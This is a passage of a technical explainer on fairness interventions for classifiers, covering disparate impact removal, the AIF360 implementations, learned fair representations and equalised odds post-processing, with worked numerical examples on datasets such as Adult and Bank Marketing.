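| Cora | 40 | 3 | 45 | 50 |
| Dan | 36 | 1 | 32 | 28 |
| Ed | 44 | 2 | 40.5 | 37 |
| Fred | 60 | 3 | 55 | 50 |

Ana works the fewest hours of the women and Dan the fewest of the men, so full repair gives both of them 28 hours, the midpoint of 20 and 36. On the original data, a classifier that selects everyone who works more than 35 hours picks Cora and all three men, for a disparate impact ratio of 0.33. After half repair it picks Cora, Ed and Fred, which raises the ratio to 0.5. After full repair it picks two women and two men, and the ratio is 1. Any other cut-off would also select equal shares of women and men after full repair, because the feature has the same distribution in both groups.

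The repair keeps the order within each sex, which is meant to preserve useful information, but changes the order between the sexes. Cora works four hours less than Ed, but her repaired value is 50 hours and his is 37. The repair in effect treats people at the same rank in their groups as equals. This makes sense for a test that understates one group's ability, but less sense for working hours, where the difference between the groups may be real. Feldman and colleagues compare the repair to a Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high school's class to the state university, regardless of how the schools compare.

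Because real groups differ in size, Feldman and colleagues create as many ranks as the smallest group has members, divide the larger group into the same number of bins, and represent each bin by its median. They also describe a second form of partial repair, which moves a value part of the way through the ordered list of values in the data instead of along the number line. This second form can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but the two forms gave similar results in the experiments.

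Disparate impact removal requires the group of every new person, because the group determines which ranking to use, whereas reweighing uses the protected attribute only in training. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid using the attribute at prediction time. They argue that doing so may expose the user to legal claims of reverse discrimination and contradicts the aim of making decisions that do not depend on the attribute.

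### Joint patterns and categories

The proof that full repair hides group membership applies to a single feature. For data with many features, Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately, which leaves the relations between features unchanged.

Even after a full repair, when neither feature alone predicts sex, a simple rule that uses both features can fail the 80% rule. In the example, the second feature is years of education. Ana has 10, Beth 12 and Cora 16, while Dan has 16, Ed 12 and Fred 10. The women and the men have the same three values, so the repair leaves education unchanged. But education rises with working hours among the women and falls among the men. If a rule selects everyone in the fully repaired data with at least 50 hours or at least 16 years of education, it picks Cora, Dan and Fred. That is one woman and two men, for a ratio of 0.5, well below the required 0.8.

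The tests in the original paper were likely to miss this because of the three algorithms Feldman and colleagues used. Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each group, so it cannot find joint patterns. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine predict from a weighted sum of the features, so they can learn almost nothing about the group once each feature has the same average in both groups. Decision trees and random forests, which combine conditions on several features, could recover more information about the group.

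The method also cannot repair unordered categories, because it has to rank people by each feature, and they can be ranked by hours worked but not by occupation. Feldman and colleagues dropped such features from the data. In Adult, that removes occupation, marital status and the revealing "relationship" column. Leaving these columns in without repair would undo much of the effect of repairing the others.

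Turning each category into a column of zeros and ones makes it numeric, but the repair then has to rank people who have the same value. If a woman with 0 in the "husband" column shares a rank with a man who has 1, the repair gives both of them 0.5, even though real people can only have 0 or 1 in that column.

### Feldman and colleagues' results on Adult

For Adult, Feldman and colleagues used every row and the dataset's own training and test files, so their results come from one split. They removed sex and race from the features. For each form of partial repair, they made ten versions of the data, with repair strengths from 0.1 to 1. They gave both income classes equal weight in the classifiers, whose settings they chose by three-fold cross-validation on balanced error rate.

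With the support vector machine, repair raised the disparate impact ratio from below 0.8 to above it. Full repair lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. The categorical features had already been dropped before the 74% was measured, so the two-point decrease does not include any accuracy lost by dropping them. Some partial repairs raised the ratio above 1, which favours women.

The same procedure on German Credit reduced balanced accuracy from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the datasets. The small loss of balanced accuracy from repair on Adult is therefore poor evidence about the loss on other datasets, including Bank Marketing, which they did not test.

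They also repaired Adult for sex and race together by ranking people within each of four groups, such as non-white women. Balanced accuracy fell about as much as it did when they repaired for sex or race alone, whichever loss was larger. They attribute this partly to the size of Adult, since even its smaller groups have enough people to rank.

They compared their classifiers with earlier methods, including learned fair representations, and reported higher accuracy at any given level of fairness. But even before any repair, their logistic regression was much more accurate and much fairer than the earlier studies' logistic regression. They suggest that giving the income classes equal weight may explain this. Part of the advantage over the other methods may therefore come from how they set up the classifier.

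### The AIF360 versions

Many later comparisons, including Chen and colleagues', use AIF360's versions of these methods instead of the original code. For reweighing, the difference is small. AIF360 uses the same formula, but it adds up existing record weights instead of counting records, and it multiplies each old weight by the new one. If every record starts with a weight of 1, the result is the same as in the paper. The user defines the two groups and can combine attributes, for instance to compare white men with non-white women. Records in neither group keep their old weights.

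Disparate impact removal differs more. AIF360 repairs for one protected attribute at a time, which must be binary according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025). The method changes the features in both the original paper and the code, although the *BiMi Sheets* fact sheet describes it as changing the labels. The repair comes from a separate package, BlackBoxAuditing. Its guide, *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)*, describes options for handling several protected features and for leaving chosen features unchanged, but AIF360 uses neither. AIF360 passes every column to the repair as numbers, including the zeros and ones that stand for categories, whereas Feldman and colleagues left out unordered categories.

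AIF360 also cannot learn the repair on the training data and then apply it to the test data. It repairs each dataset using that dataset's own ranks, and according to its documentation, the two repairs match only if each group's features have the same distribution in both datasets. On Bank Marketing, the repaired values of a client under 25 therefore depend on which other clients under 25 are in the same test set, probably about 260 in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

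After the repair, AIF360 puts the protected attribute back among the features, so the user has to delete it before training. Version 0.2.3 always takes the restored values from the first protected attribute in the dataset's list. If race comes first and the user repairs for sex, the sex column ends up containing race values.

Bellamy and colleagues prepared their data differently for disparate impact removal than for most of the other methods, so even the classifiers with no intervention have different scores. Readers of their charts should therefore compare a repaired classifier with its own unrepaired version before comparing it with a reweighed one.

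## Learned fair representations

Learned fair representations replace the original columns of the data, whereas reweighing and disparate impact removal keep them and change the weights or values. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) describes an impartial party that converts everyone's record into a form that hides the person's group. A company then trains any classifier it likes, but only on the converted records.

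"Learning Fair Representations" (2013) aims for both parity between groups and "individual fairness", meaning that similar people get similar predictions. An earlier proposal with similar aims needed someone to define how similar any two people are, and did not specify how to handle people outside the original data. The 2013 method learns part of the similarity measure and also works for new people.

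### Prototypes

The method describes each person by how close they are to a small number $K$ of prototypes. A prototype is an invented record with a value for every feature, and the algorithm learns those values. The distance between person $n$ and prototype $k$ is

$$d(x_n, v_k) = \sum_i \alpha_i (x_{ni} - v_{ki})^2$$

where $x_{ni}$ is the person's value for feature $i$, $v_{ki}$ is the prototype's value, and $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight that sets how much the feature counts. A softmax turns the distances into memberships, which are positive and add up to 1:

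$$M_{nk} = \frac{e^{-d(x_n, v_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-d(x_n, v_j)}}$$

Closer prototypes get larger memberships. These $K$ numbers are the new representation.

Each prototype also has a learned number $w_k$ between 0 and 1, its estimated chance of the favourable label. A person's score $\hat{y}_n$ is the average of these chances, weighted by membership. The same weighted average of the prototypes' features gives a rough reconstruction $\hat{x}_n$ of the original record:

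$$\hat{y}_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{nk} w_k \qquad \hat{x}_n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} M_{nk} v_k$$

Gina, an invented woman, has education one standard deviation above average and exactly average working hours. There are two prototypes, and every feature weight is 1.

| | Gina | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Working hours | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Distance from Gina | | 2 | 0.5 |
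| Gina's membership | | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Chance of a high income | | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Her memberships are 0.18 and 0.82, found by dividing $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ by their sum. Her score is 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.7 = 0.59. Her reconstructed record is 1.23 for education and 0.23 for hours, both slightly too high.

In the full version of the method, men and women have separate feature weights. If the men's weight for working hours were zero, a man with the same record as Gina would have a membership of 0.68 in the second prototype and a score of 0.51. Zemel and colleagues defend this flexibility with the example of two communities, one where good economics grades predict success at university and one where sporting achievement does. But two people who differ only in sex can then get different predictions. Like disparate impact removal, this version also requires the group of every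 new person.

### The loss

The algorithm chooses the prototypes, their chances and the feature weights to minimise a sum of three terms:

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

The user sets $A_z$, $A_x$ and $A_y$, which control how much each term counts. The fairness term compares the average membership of each prototype among women, $\bar{M}_{0k}$, with the average among men, $\bar{M}_{1k}$:

$$L_z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| \bar{M}_{0k} - \bar{M}_{1k} \right|$$

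If women average 0.7 and 0.3 on the two prototypes and men average 0.5 and 0.5, $L_z$ is 0.4. The other terms penalise poor reconstructions and poor predictions:

$$L_x = \sum_n \sum_i (x_{ni} - \hat{x}_{ni})^2$$

$$L_y = -\sum_n \left[ y_n \log \hat{y}_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-\hat{y}_n) \right]$$

Gina adds about 0.1 to $L_x$. She adds 0.53 to $L_y$ if she really has a high income and 0.89 if she doesn't.

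As printed, $L_x$ and $L_y$ are sums over every person in the training data, whereas $L_z$ is at most 2. With tens of thousands of people, the fairness term would hardly matter at any weight that Zemel and colleagues tried, so their code presumably used averages. Anyone who copies the published weights into another implementation should check whether it uses sums or averages.

### Equal averages and equal decisions

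When $L_z$ is zero, men and women have the same average score, because the score is a weighted sum of memberships. Equal averages do not guarantee parity once a threshold turns scores into decisions. Suppose every woman has memberships of 0.5 and 0.5, while half of the men have 0.95 and 0.05 and the other half have 0.05 and 0.95. The average memberships match, so $L_z$ is zero. With the chances in Gina's example, all the women score 0.4, and the men score 0.13 or 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 selects half of the men and none of the women.

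The guarantee would hold if each person were represented by a single prototype, drawn at random using their memberships as probabilities. Any classifier given only this prototype would select men and women at equal rates. Zemel and colleagues state their theory in terms of such a draw, but in their experiments they give the classifier the memberships instead.

Their tests for leftover information about sex have the same limitation. On Adult's test data, men's and women's average membership of any prototype differed by at most 0.0027, which is tiny but again concerns only averages. They also trained a predictor to guess sex from the memberships, and it did much worse than one that used the original features. However, that predictor was a weighted sum, and in the example above a weighted sum can't predict sex, even though the memberships are enough to tell the men from the women.

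### The original experiment on Adult

Zemel and colleagues used the 45,222 complete rows of Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. They compared their method with ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a discrimination penalty, and four variants of a naive Bayes classifier trained on massaged labels. They fixed $A_x$ at 0.01 and tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for the other two weights, plus 0 for $A_z$, which makes 30 combinations.

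They chose among these on a validation set, first by the smallest parity gap and then by the largest accuracy minus parity gap. The results for Adult appear only as bar charts. According to the text, the method reached very small gaps with "fairly high accuracy", and its predictions for similar people were more consistent than those of the other methods. The massaged naive Bayes classifier also did quite well on Adult and fell behind mainly on a larger set of health records.

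Both selection rules can favour a classifier that always predicts no, which is a problem for this method. That classifier has no parity gap, so no model can beat it on the first rule. On the second rule it scores about 0.75, its accuracy on Adult. Kamiran and Calders's decision tree scores about 0.70 before any intervention and 0.81 with preferential sampling. The second rule therefore ranks the useless classifier above an ordinary decision tree, though below the tree with preferential sampling.

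### Failed runs and collapse

The loss is not convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can stop at a poor solution. Swapping the two prototypes, along with their chances, leaves the loss unchanged. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between the original and swapped solutions would be at least as good as either. At that point the two prototypes are identical, everyone has a membership of 0.5 in each, and everyone gets the same score. If the original solution has a lower loss than this halfway point, the loss cannot be convex.

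Zemel and colleagues minimised the loss with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based algorithm, so the result depends on the starting point. L-BFGS also assumes a smooth function, but the absolute values in the fairness term $L_z$ have a kink at zero, which is where minimising $L_z$ pushes them. Some runs may therefore stop early or fail to converge.

A run can also end in label collapse, where the classifier predicts the same label for everyone. This happens when all the prototypes are identical, which a large $A_z$ encourages because identical prototypes make $L_z$ zero. It can also happen with distinct prototypes. A score always lies between the smallest and the largest $w_k$, so if no $w_k$ exceeds 0.5, nobody passes a threshold of 0.5. This can easily happen on Adult, where only a quarter of people have the favourable label. With distinct prototypes, the scores still rank people, so a lower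 threshold may make the model usable. In both cases, the collapsed classifier scores as perfectly fair, like the always-no classifier.

Few published figures show how often learned fair representations fails. *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies* (2024) observes that most comparison studies in statistics and machine learning do not report failures. Simson and colleagues do report them. They ran the AIF360 version of the method on their corpus, FairGround, using five seeds for each of 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, for a total of 680 runs. It "occasionally" failed because it did not converge or because the labels collapsed, and in some cases it was unusable. They chart the share of failed runs but give no percentage in the text. They also reran failed experiments in three further rounds with fewer jobs in parallel, so an overloaded computer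 is unlikely to explain all the remaining failures.

Near-collapse is harder to spot because the run finishes and produces good fairness scores. Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, tested 12 interventions on 21,568 Romanian consumer loans, comparing applicants under 25 with older ones. Learned fair representations met all five of the study's fairness criteria, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.776 to 0.578. On German Credit it fell from 0.712 to 0.553. A model that approves everyone would meet the criteria just as well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5, though Moldovan calls the method's results promising.

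The same study shows that methods without prototypes can also have this weakness. Disparate impact removal met all five criteria on the Romanian loans too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.507. The figures are averages over ten folds, so some of the models could have worked while others collapsed.

### Does hiding the group make decisions fair?

Suppose that a run succeeds and the representation really does hide everyone's sex. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that this can make a classifier less fair. They call a representation marginally invariant if it has the same distribution in every group. Any classifier that uses only such a representation satisfies parity, and with unequal base rates parity has a price. If a classifier selects a share $p$ of a group in which a share $\pi$ truly has the favourable label, it must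 be wrong about at least $|\pi - p|$ of that group. With the same $p$ for both groups, their error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ satisfy

$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

On Adult, the right-hand side of the bound is about 0.20, and the earlier classifier that picked 21 men and 21 women meets it exactly. No informative classifier can satisfy both parity and equalised odds here, so hiding group membership must also leave a gap in true or false positive rates.

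To measure the effect, Parikh and colleagues removed half the high-earning women from Adult, which lowered the women's base rate to 6% and left the men's at 31%. They compared an ordinary model with one trained on a nearly invariant representation. The table gives averages over three seeds. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, and guessing gives 0.5.

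| | Ordinary model | Invariant model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, predicting income | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, recovering sex | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| **Tuned threshold** | | |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Parity gap | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Equalised odds gap | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| **Threshold of 0.5** | | |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Parity gap | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Equalised odds gap | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The tuned threshold maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and was about 0.2 for both models. At that threshold, invariance nearly removed the parity gap but widened the odds gap. At the default threshold of 0.5, it seems to have closed both gaps, but the invariant model predicts few high incomes there, and its accuracy of 0.78 is about what a classifier that never predicts a high income would get on these data. The improvement in equalised odds at 0.5 is largely due to the collapse described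 above, and researchers who used only that threshold would have reported it as a success.

The odds gap widened on Adult and three of the four other tabular datasets, but it narrowed on COMPAS and in both chest X-ray tests. The Adult result comes from data with an artificially enlarged difference in base rates.

Whether the wider gap is unjust depends on the labels. On average, the invariant model overestimated women's chance of a high income by about 12 percentage points and underestimated men's by 11. Someone who thinks women were underpaid in 1994 may want a correction in that direction. Parikh and colleagues' objection is strongest when the label is a fact that discrimination did not shape, as with many medical diagnoses.

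They prefer to match the groups separately within each true label, which implies equalised odds and allows the groups to differ overall. On Adult, this version had an odds gap of 0.08 at the tuned threshold and an AUROC of 0.86. However, the appendix reports odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for individual seeds, so the 0.08 figure is doubtful.

Parikh and colleagues used Fair Normalizing Flows, a 2022 method that estimates how common each combination of features is in each group and transforms the data so that the groups' whole distributions match. None of these experiments used the prototypes of the 2013 method, which matches only the groups' average memberships and includes a reconstruction term to preserve other information. The 2013 method may therefore leave more information about sex in the representation, which would weaken both the guarantee of parity and the side effects. The bound on errors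 applies to any method that achieves parity, but the figures in the table do not carry over to the 2013 method.

### Reusing a representation

The best argument for fair representations is that data converted once can serve many later models. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* proves that limiting the information a representation carries about the group also limits the parity gap of any decision algorithm that uses it. A regulator could then check the representation once instead of auditing every classifier. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) reports that ordinary classifiers trained on such representations are fair even on tasks not used to learn the representation.

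Zemel and colleagues removed age from the Adult features, learned prototypes for predicting income, and then used the memberships to predict age. Compared with a predictor that used the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the parity gap by more than 97%. The new predictor was a weighted sum of memberships, so equal average memberships across groups are enough to give it parity. The test therefore does not show how a decision tree or a neural network would behave on the same data.

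Reuse also depends on the population staying the same. Parikh and colleagues trained an invariant model on data with equal base rates and then tested it, unchanged, on data where the rates differed. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19.

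## Equalised odds post-processing

Unlike the three methods above, equalised odds post-processing changes only the trained classifier's predictions. Hardt and colleagues introduced it in the paper that defined equalised odds.

Fitting the correction requires predictions, true labels and groups, but none of the features. The eight counts used to calculate the fairness metrics are enough, so a bank could share only those counts, with random noise added to protect individual clients.

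### The error rates each group can reach

The corrected classifier starts from a person's group and original prediction, and in effect tosses a weighted coin. Each group $g$ has two probabilities: $p_{1g}$ is the chance that a yes stays a yes, and $p_{0g}$ is the chance that a no becomes a yes. The group's new rates are

$$TPR'_g = p_{1g}\,TPR_g + p_{0g}\,(1-TPR_g)$$

$$FPR'_g = p_{1g}\,FPR_g + p_{0g}\,(1-FPR_g)$$

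Each group's result is a point on a graph with the false positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate (TPR) on the vertical axis. Rejecting everyone gives (0, 0), and accepting everyone gives (1, 1). Keeping every prediction gives the original point, (FPR, TPR), and reversing every prediction gives (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). By mixing these four options at random, the correction can reach any point in the quadrilateral with those corners, but no point outside it.

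The two groups' figures always overlap, at least along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where predictions carry no information about the true label. Any point in the overlap satisfies equalised odds, because both groups can have those rates. The remaining task is to find the best one. If $b$ is the overall base rate, the share of wrong predictions at a common point is

$$b\,(1-TPR') + (1-b)\,FPR'$$

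Minimising this over the four probabilities, with both rates equal across groups, is a linear program because the unknowns are only multiplied by known numbers and added up. A standard solver finds the exact optimum, so there are no failed starts as with learned fair representations. However, there can be several optima. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, point out that when half of all people have the favourable label, adding the same amount to all four probabilities leaves the error unchanged.

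### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has the invented error rates in the first two rows of the table, and 25% of people have the favourable label, about the same share as in Adult.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original false positive rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Original true positive rate | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Yes predictions kept | 78% | 100% |
| No predictions turned into yes | 0% | 3% |
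| New false positive rate | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| New true positive rate | 0.466 | 0.466 |

The best point must lie on the upper edge of the overlap. Group A's upper edge rises from (0, 0) to (0.10, 0.60) with a slope of 6, then continues to (1, 1) with a slope of 0.44. Group B's rises to (0.05, 0.45) with a slope of 9, then continues with a slope of 0.58. The first part of A's edge crosses the second part of B's where

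$$6x = 0.45 + 0.58\,(x - 0.05)$$

which gives a false positive rate $x$ of about 0.078 and a true positive rate of about 0.466. The upper edge of the overlap follows A's line to this corner and B's line after it.

The corner is the most accurate point on the edge. Each extra point of false positive rate adds mistakes among the 75% of people without the favourable label, and each extra point of true positive rate removes mistakes among the other 25%. Moving right along the edge therefore improves accuracy only where the slope is above 0.75/0.25, or 3. The slope is 6 before the corner and 0.58 after it.

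If both groups have a base rate of 25%, the original classifier is correct for about 82.5% of the people in each group, and the corrected one for about 80.8%. Most of the changed predictions are in group A, where 22% of yes predictions become no. Group B's accuracy also falls slightly, because its true positive rate rises by less than two percentage points while its false positive rate rises by almost three.

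### Why a low base rate can lead to rejecting everyone

With the same error rates and a base rate of 12.7%, as in the complete rows of Bank Marketing, moving right raises accuracy only where the slope is above 0.873/0.127, or 6.9. The slope from (0, 0) to the corner is still 6, so the most accurate solution is to reject everyone, at (0, 0), with an accuracy of 87.3% compared with 86.4% at the corner. In this example, rejecting everyone is the most accurate solution whenever the base rate is below one in seven.

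The always-no classifier is a correct solution, because it satisfies equalised odds and the linear program maximises only accuracy. Hardt and colleagues allow the two kinds of mistake to be weighted differently, and if a missed subscriber counts at least 1.15 times as much as a wasted call, the corner is optimal again. If the objective is balanced accuracy, the required slope is only 1. Two implementations with different objectives can therefore turn the same predictions into very different classifiers.

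Post-processing that optimises balanced accuracy under a parity constraint can raise the rate of positive predictions well above the actual rate. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, ran Fairlearn's post-processing tool with a balanced-accuracy objective in eight evaluations. In one, on US consumer loans, the original model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. After post-processing for parity between income groups, it predicted default for about 40% of each group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Narla did not test the balanced-accuracy objective without the parity constraint, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

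### Scores and thresholds

If the correction has only yes and no predictions, it changes yes to no for strong and weak candidates in group A with equal probability. With scores, it can choose better by raising group A's threshold, which rejects the lowest-scoring candidates first.

Suppose a stricter threshold gives group A a false positive rate of 0.05 and a true positive rate of 0.45, the same as group B. The groups then match without randomising any predictions, and accuracy stays at 82.5% at a base rate of 25%. The classifier remains useful even at a base rate of 12.7%, because the slope from (0, 0) to this point is 9, well above the 6.9 needed. The collapse in the earlier example was partly due to discarding the scores.

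With real data, a single threshold per group can rarely equalise both true and false positive rates. Varying a group's threshold traces out its ROC curve, and the curves for two groups may cross only at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Hardt and colleagues then use two thresholds within a group, accepting everyone above the upper one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and accepting those in between at random with a fixed probability. The best combinations of true and false positive rates that both groups can reach lie along whichever group's curve is lower at each false positive rate, so the group with the least accurate scores limits the result for everyone.

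Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it can be met without randomising predictions. One threshold per group is enough, and each group can stay on its own ROC curve.

Hardt and colleagues measured the lost profit using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. The lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single threshold for everyone and 92.8% under equal opportunity. It kept 80.2% under equalised odds, because it could no longer benefit from its more accurate scores for white applicants. Under demographic parity, it kept 69.8%.

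### When post-processing is close to optimal

Post-processing cannot recover information that the score lacks. The ideal score, known as the Bayes-optimal regressor, is the true probability of the favourable label given all of a person's features and their group. Hardt and colleagues prove that this score and the group are enough to build the best classifier that satisfies equalised odds, so no change to the data or the training could improve on post-processing this score.

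For an imperfect score, they prove that some corrected classifier satisfies

$$\text{loss} \leq \text{lowest loss under equalised odds} + 2\sqrt{2}\,d$$

Here $d$ measures how far the score is from the ideal one. It is the largest difference, across all groups, true labels and thresholds, between the shares of people above the threshold under the two scores. The theorem assumes a binary label and a bounded loss, which is at most 1 per mistake in the proof. It also assumes that the analyst knows the true error rates instead of estimating them from a sample.

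If $d$ is 0.01, the corrected classifier's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points above the best possible. This bound is loose for comparing methods, since preferential sampling lowered a decision tree's accuracy on Adult by less than that.

The theorem also compares the result only with other classifiers that satisfy equalised odds, so the loss relative to the original classifier can still be large. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

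Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed cases where the correction fails badly (*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, 2017). In one, half of all people have the favourable label. A person's group matches their label 90% of the time, and a single yes-or-no feature matches it 80% of the time. Among people with the same label, the group and the feature are unrelated.

The most accurate classifier ignores the feature and predicts yes for everyone in one group and no for everyone in the other. It is right 90% of the time, but its true positive rates for the two groups are 1 and 0. Because every member of a group gets the same prediction, post-processing can satisfy equalised odds only with a classifier that is right half the time. A classifier that used only the feature would also satisfy equalised odds and be right 80% of the time.

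This does not contradict the theorem, because a yes-or-no prediction is not the ideal score. Depending on the feature, the ideal score here is 0.97 or 0.69 in one group and 0.31 or 0.03 in the other. Thresholds of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second would recover the feature exactly, but the classifier loses this information by rounding its scores at 0.5 before the correction.

In a second counterexample, post-processing fails even when it uses scores. If a linear model may use only one input, or if its weights are tightly limited, the best model again uses only the group, and post-processing again produces a constant. A heavily simplified model is therefore a poor starting point for post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023) report in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that such cases did not arise in the real datasets they tested.

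Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove more generally that correcting yes-or-no predictions can never beat imposing equalised odds during training with the same loss, and may do worse, because the correction can use only a person's group and original prediction. They note that this is compatible with the optimality result for scores. In their experiments with logistic regression, post-processing had the smallest violation of equalised odds among the methods compared, but not the lowest error.

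### Estimating the rates from a sample

The analyst has to estimate each group's error rates, which is hard for small groups. Woodworth and colleagues give a formula for a sample size sufficient to distinguish a classifier with no gap in error rates between groups from one with a gap of a chosen size. For clients under 25 in Bank Marketing, a gap of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.5 million records, roughly 50 times the number of complete rows. The formula is conservative, so fewer records may well be enough, but a correction that equalises the rates in one sample of young clients should not be expected to equalise them exactly in the next.

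Narla's results show the same difficulty. Post-processing for equalised odds reduced the gap in 15 of 21 combinations of model and evaluation, although two of the eight evaluations used the same law-school data. Some of the gaps mean little. On COMPAS, one model's gap before post-processing was 1.00, the worst possible value, but it fell to 0.296 when Narla left out seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant.

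Fitting the thresholds on the training records can also cause problems. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so its errors on them are a poor guide to its errors on new people. For a random forest that predicted students' maths results, parity thresholds chosen on the training records widened the gap between the sexes from 0.235 to 0.363, while thresholds chosen on held-out records reduced it to 0.007. For logistic regression and boosted trees, holding out records gave smaller improvements in all four cases that Narla checked.

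### Random decisions about individuals

An applicant might reasonably object to being refused a loan at random. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) adds that randomising discards information the lender already has, and that chance, rather than the uncertainty of their cases, determines which people lose out. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) derives a related method that withholds predictions at random, and concedes that most practitioners would object to it, especially in health care and criminal justice.

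*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two-threshold post-processing of credit scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being almost as creditworthy as the one with 25. Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant can have.

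The remedy replaces the fixed probability of acceptance between the two thresholds with one that rises smoothly with the score. Similar applicants in the same group then have similar chances, and a better score always helps, though chance still decides some cases. In tests on credit scores and on COMPAS, this preserved accuracy and equal error rates between groups.

Tang and Zhang show that a classifier without randomness can satisfy equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data, so removing chance usually means giving up equalised odds. Narla found that Fairlearn's tool gave different results on identical runs until the random seed was set at the prediction step. Fixing the seed makes the draws repeatable, but they remain just as arbitrary for the applicant.

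Equal opportunity avoids randomising predictions but leaves false positives unconstrained. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, show how this can go wrong on a replica of a Canadian college's system for identifying students at risk of not finishing. They tested six post-processing methods, though not the one by Hardt and colleagues. One method nearly closed the gap in true positive rates between men and women by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling women wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84%, so advisers would not have been alerted to most of them. Under a strict limit on the gap between domestic and international students, the same method predicted failure for everyone.

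### Knowing the group when deciding

The correction requires knowing each new person's group, because the randomisation or threshold depends on it. A bank knows its clients' ages, but many organisations do not record race, or hold unreliable data on it.

Unreliable group labels may be good enough for fitting the correction. Awasthi and colleagues prove that fitting with them never widens the gaps if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true label and group, errors in the group label must be unrelated to the classifier's predictions. Second, for each true label, the two groups' mislabelling rates must add up to at most 1, with neither group entirely mislabelled. If either condition fails, the correction can widen the gaps. The proof also assumes that the true group is available when the classifier makes its decisions.

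*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) modifies the linear program for cases where the group label is available only in a form scrambled to protect privacy. The correction uses the scrambled label but equalises error rates between the true groups.

*CAFP* (2026) does not use the label at prediction time. It runs the model once for each value of the protected attribute and averages the predictions. This removes only the model's direct use of the attribute and does not force the error rates to match.

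### Different thresholds for different groups

Group thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. McConvey and colleagues raise this objection about students who have identical risk scores but receive different support. Kamiran and Calders's warning about claims of reverse discrimination applies especially here, because the decision rule explicitly treats the groups differently.

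Legality depends on the country and the use. According to McConvey and colleagues, Canadian human rights frameworks permit the use of demographic data to promote equity, and the main legal concern is discriminatory outcomes. Narla notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act governs discrimination in US lending but does not adopt the four-fifths rule, so a lender cannot assume that a ratio above 0.8 makes its thresholds lawful.

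One reply is that avoiding group thresholds can rule out the best classifier. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule under demographic parity, or under equal true positive rates, always uses group-specific thresholds. A single threshold also had unequal effects in the credit data, where it made Black applicants who would not default much less likely to qualify than white applicants who would not.

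However, group thresholds do not always achieve much. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a review for epidemiologists, describes a team that applied race-specific thresholds to an opioid misuse classifier. The thresholds only partly reduced the inequities in treatment referrals.

Hardt and colleagues accept that their correction can amount to "predictive affirmative action". They defend it by arguing that it moves the burden of uncertain predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better data.

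They also show why the data alone are not enough to determine whether the adjustment is justified. They construct two scenarios in which groups, true labels and scores have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the score uses group membership as a shortcut, and the adjustment removes that shortcut. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which predicts repayment and differs between groups, and the adjustment introduces a preference. A court or regulator would have to know how the score was produced to tell the scenarios apart.

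## Comparing methods that trade accuracy for fairness

All four interventions can narrow a gap between groups, but they can also make a classifier less accurate. When one method leaves a smaller gap and another makes fewer mistakes, ranking them requires a definition of "better".

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

The table describes four invented models for a population in which 25% of people have the favourable label. The original model has no fairness intervention.

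| Model | Accuracy | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.04 |

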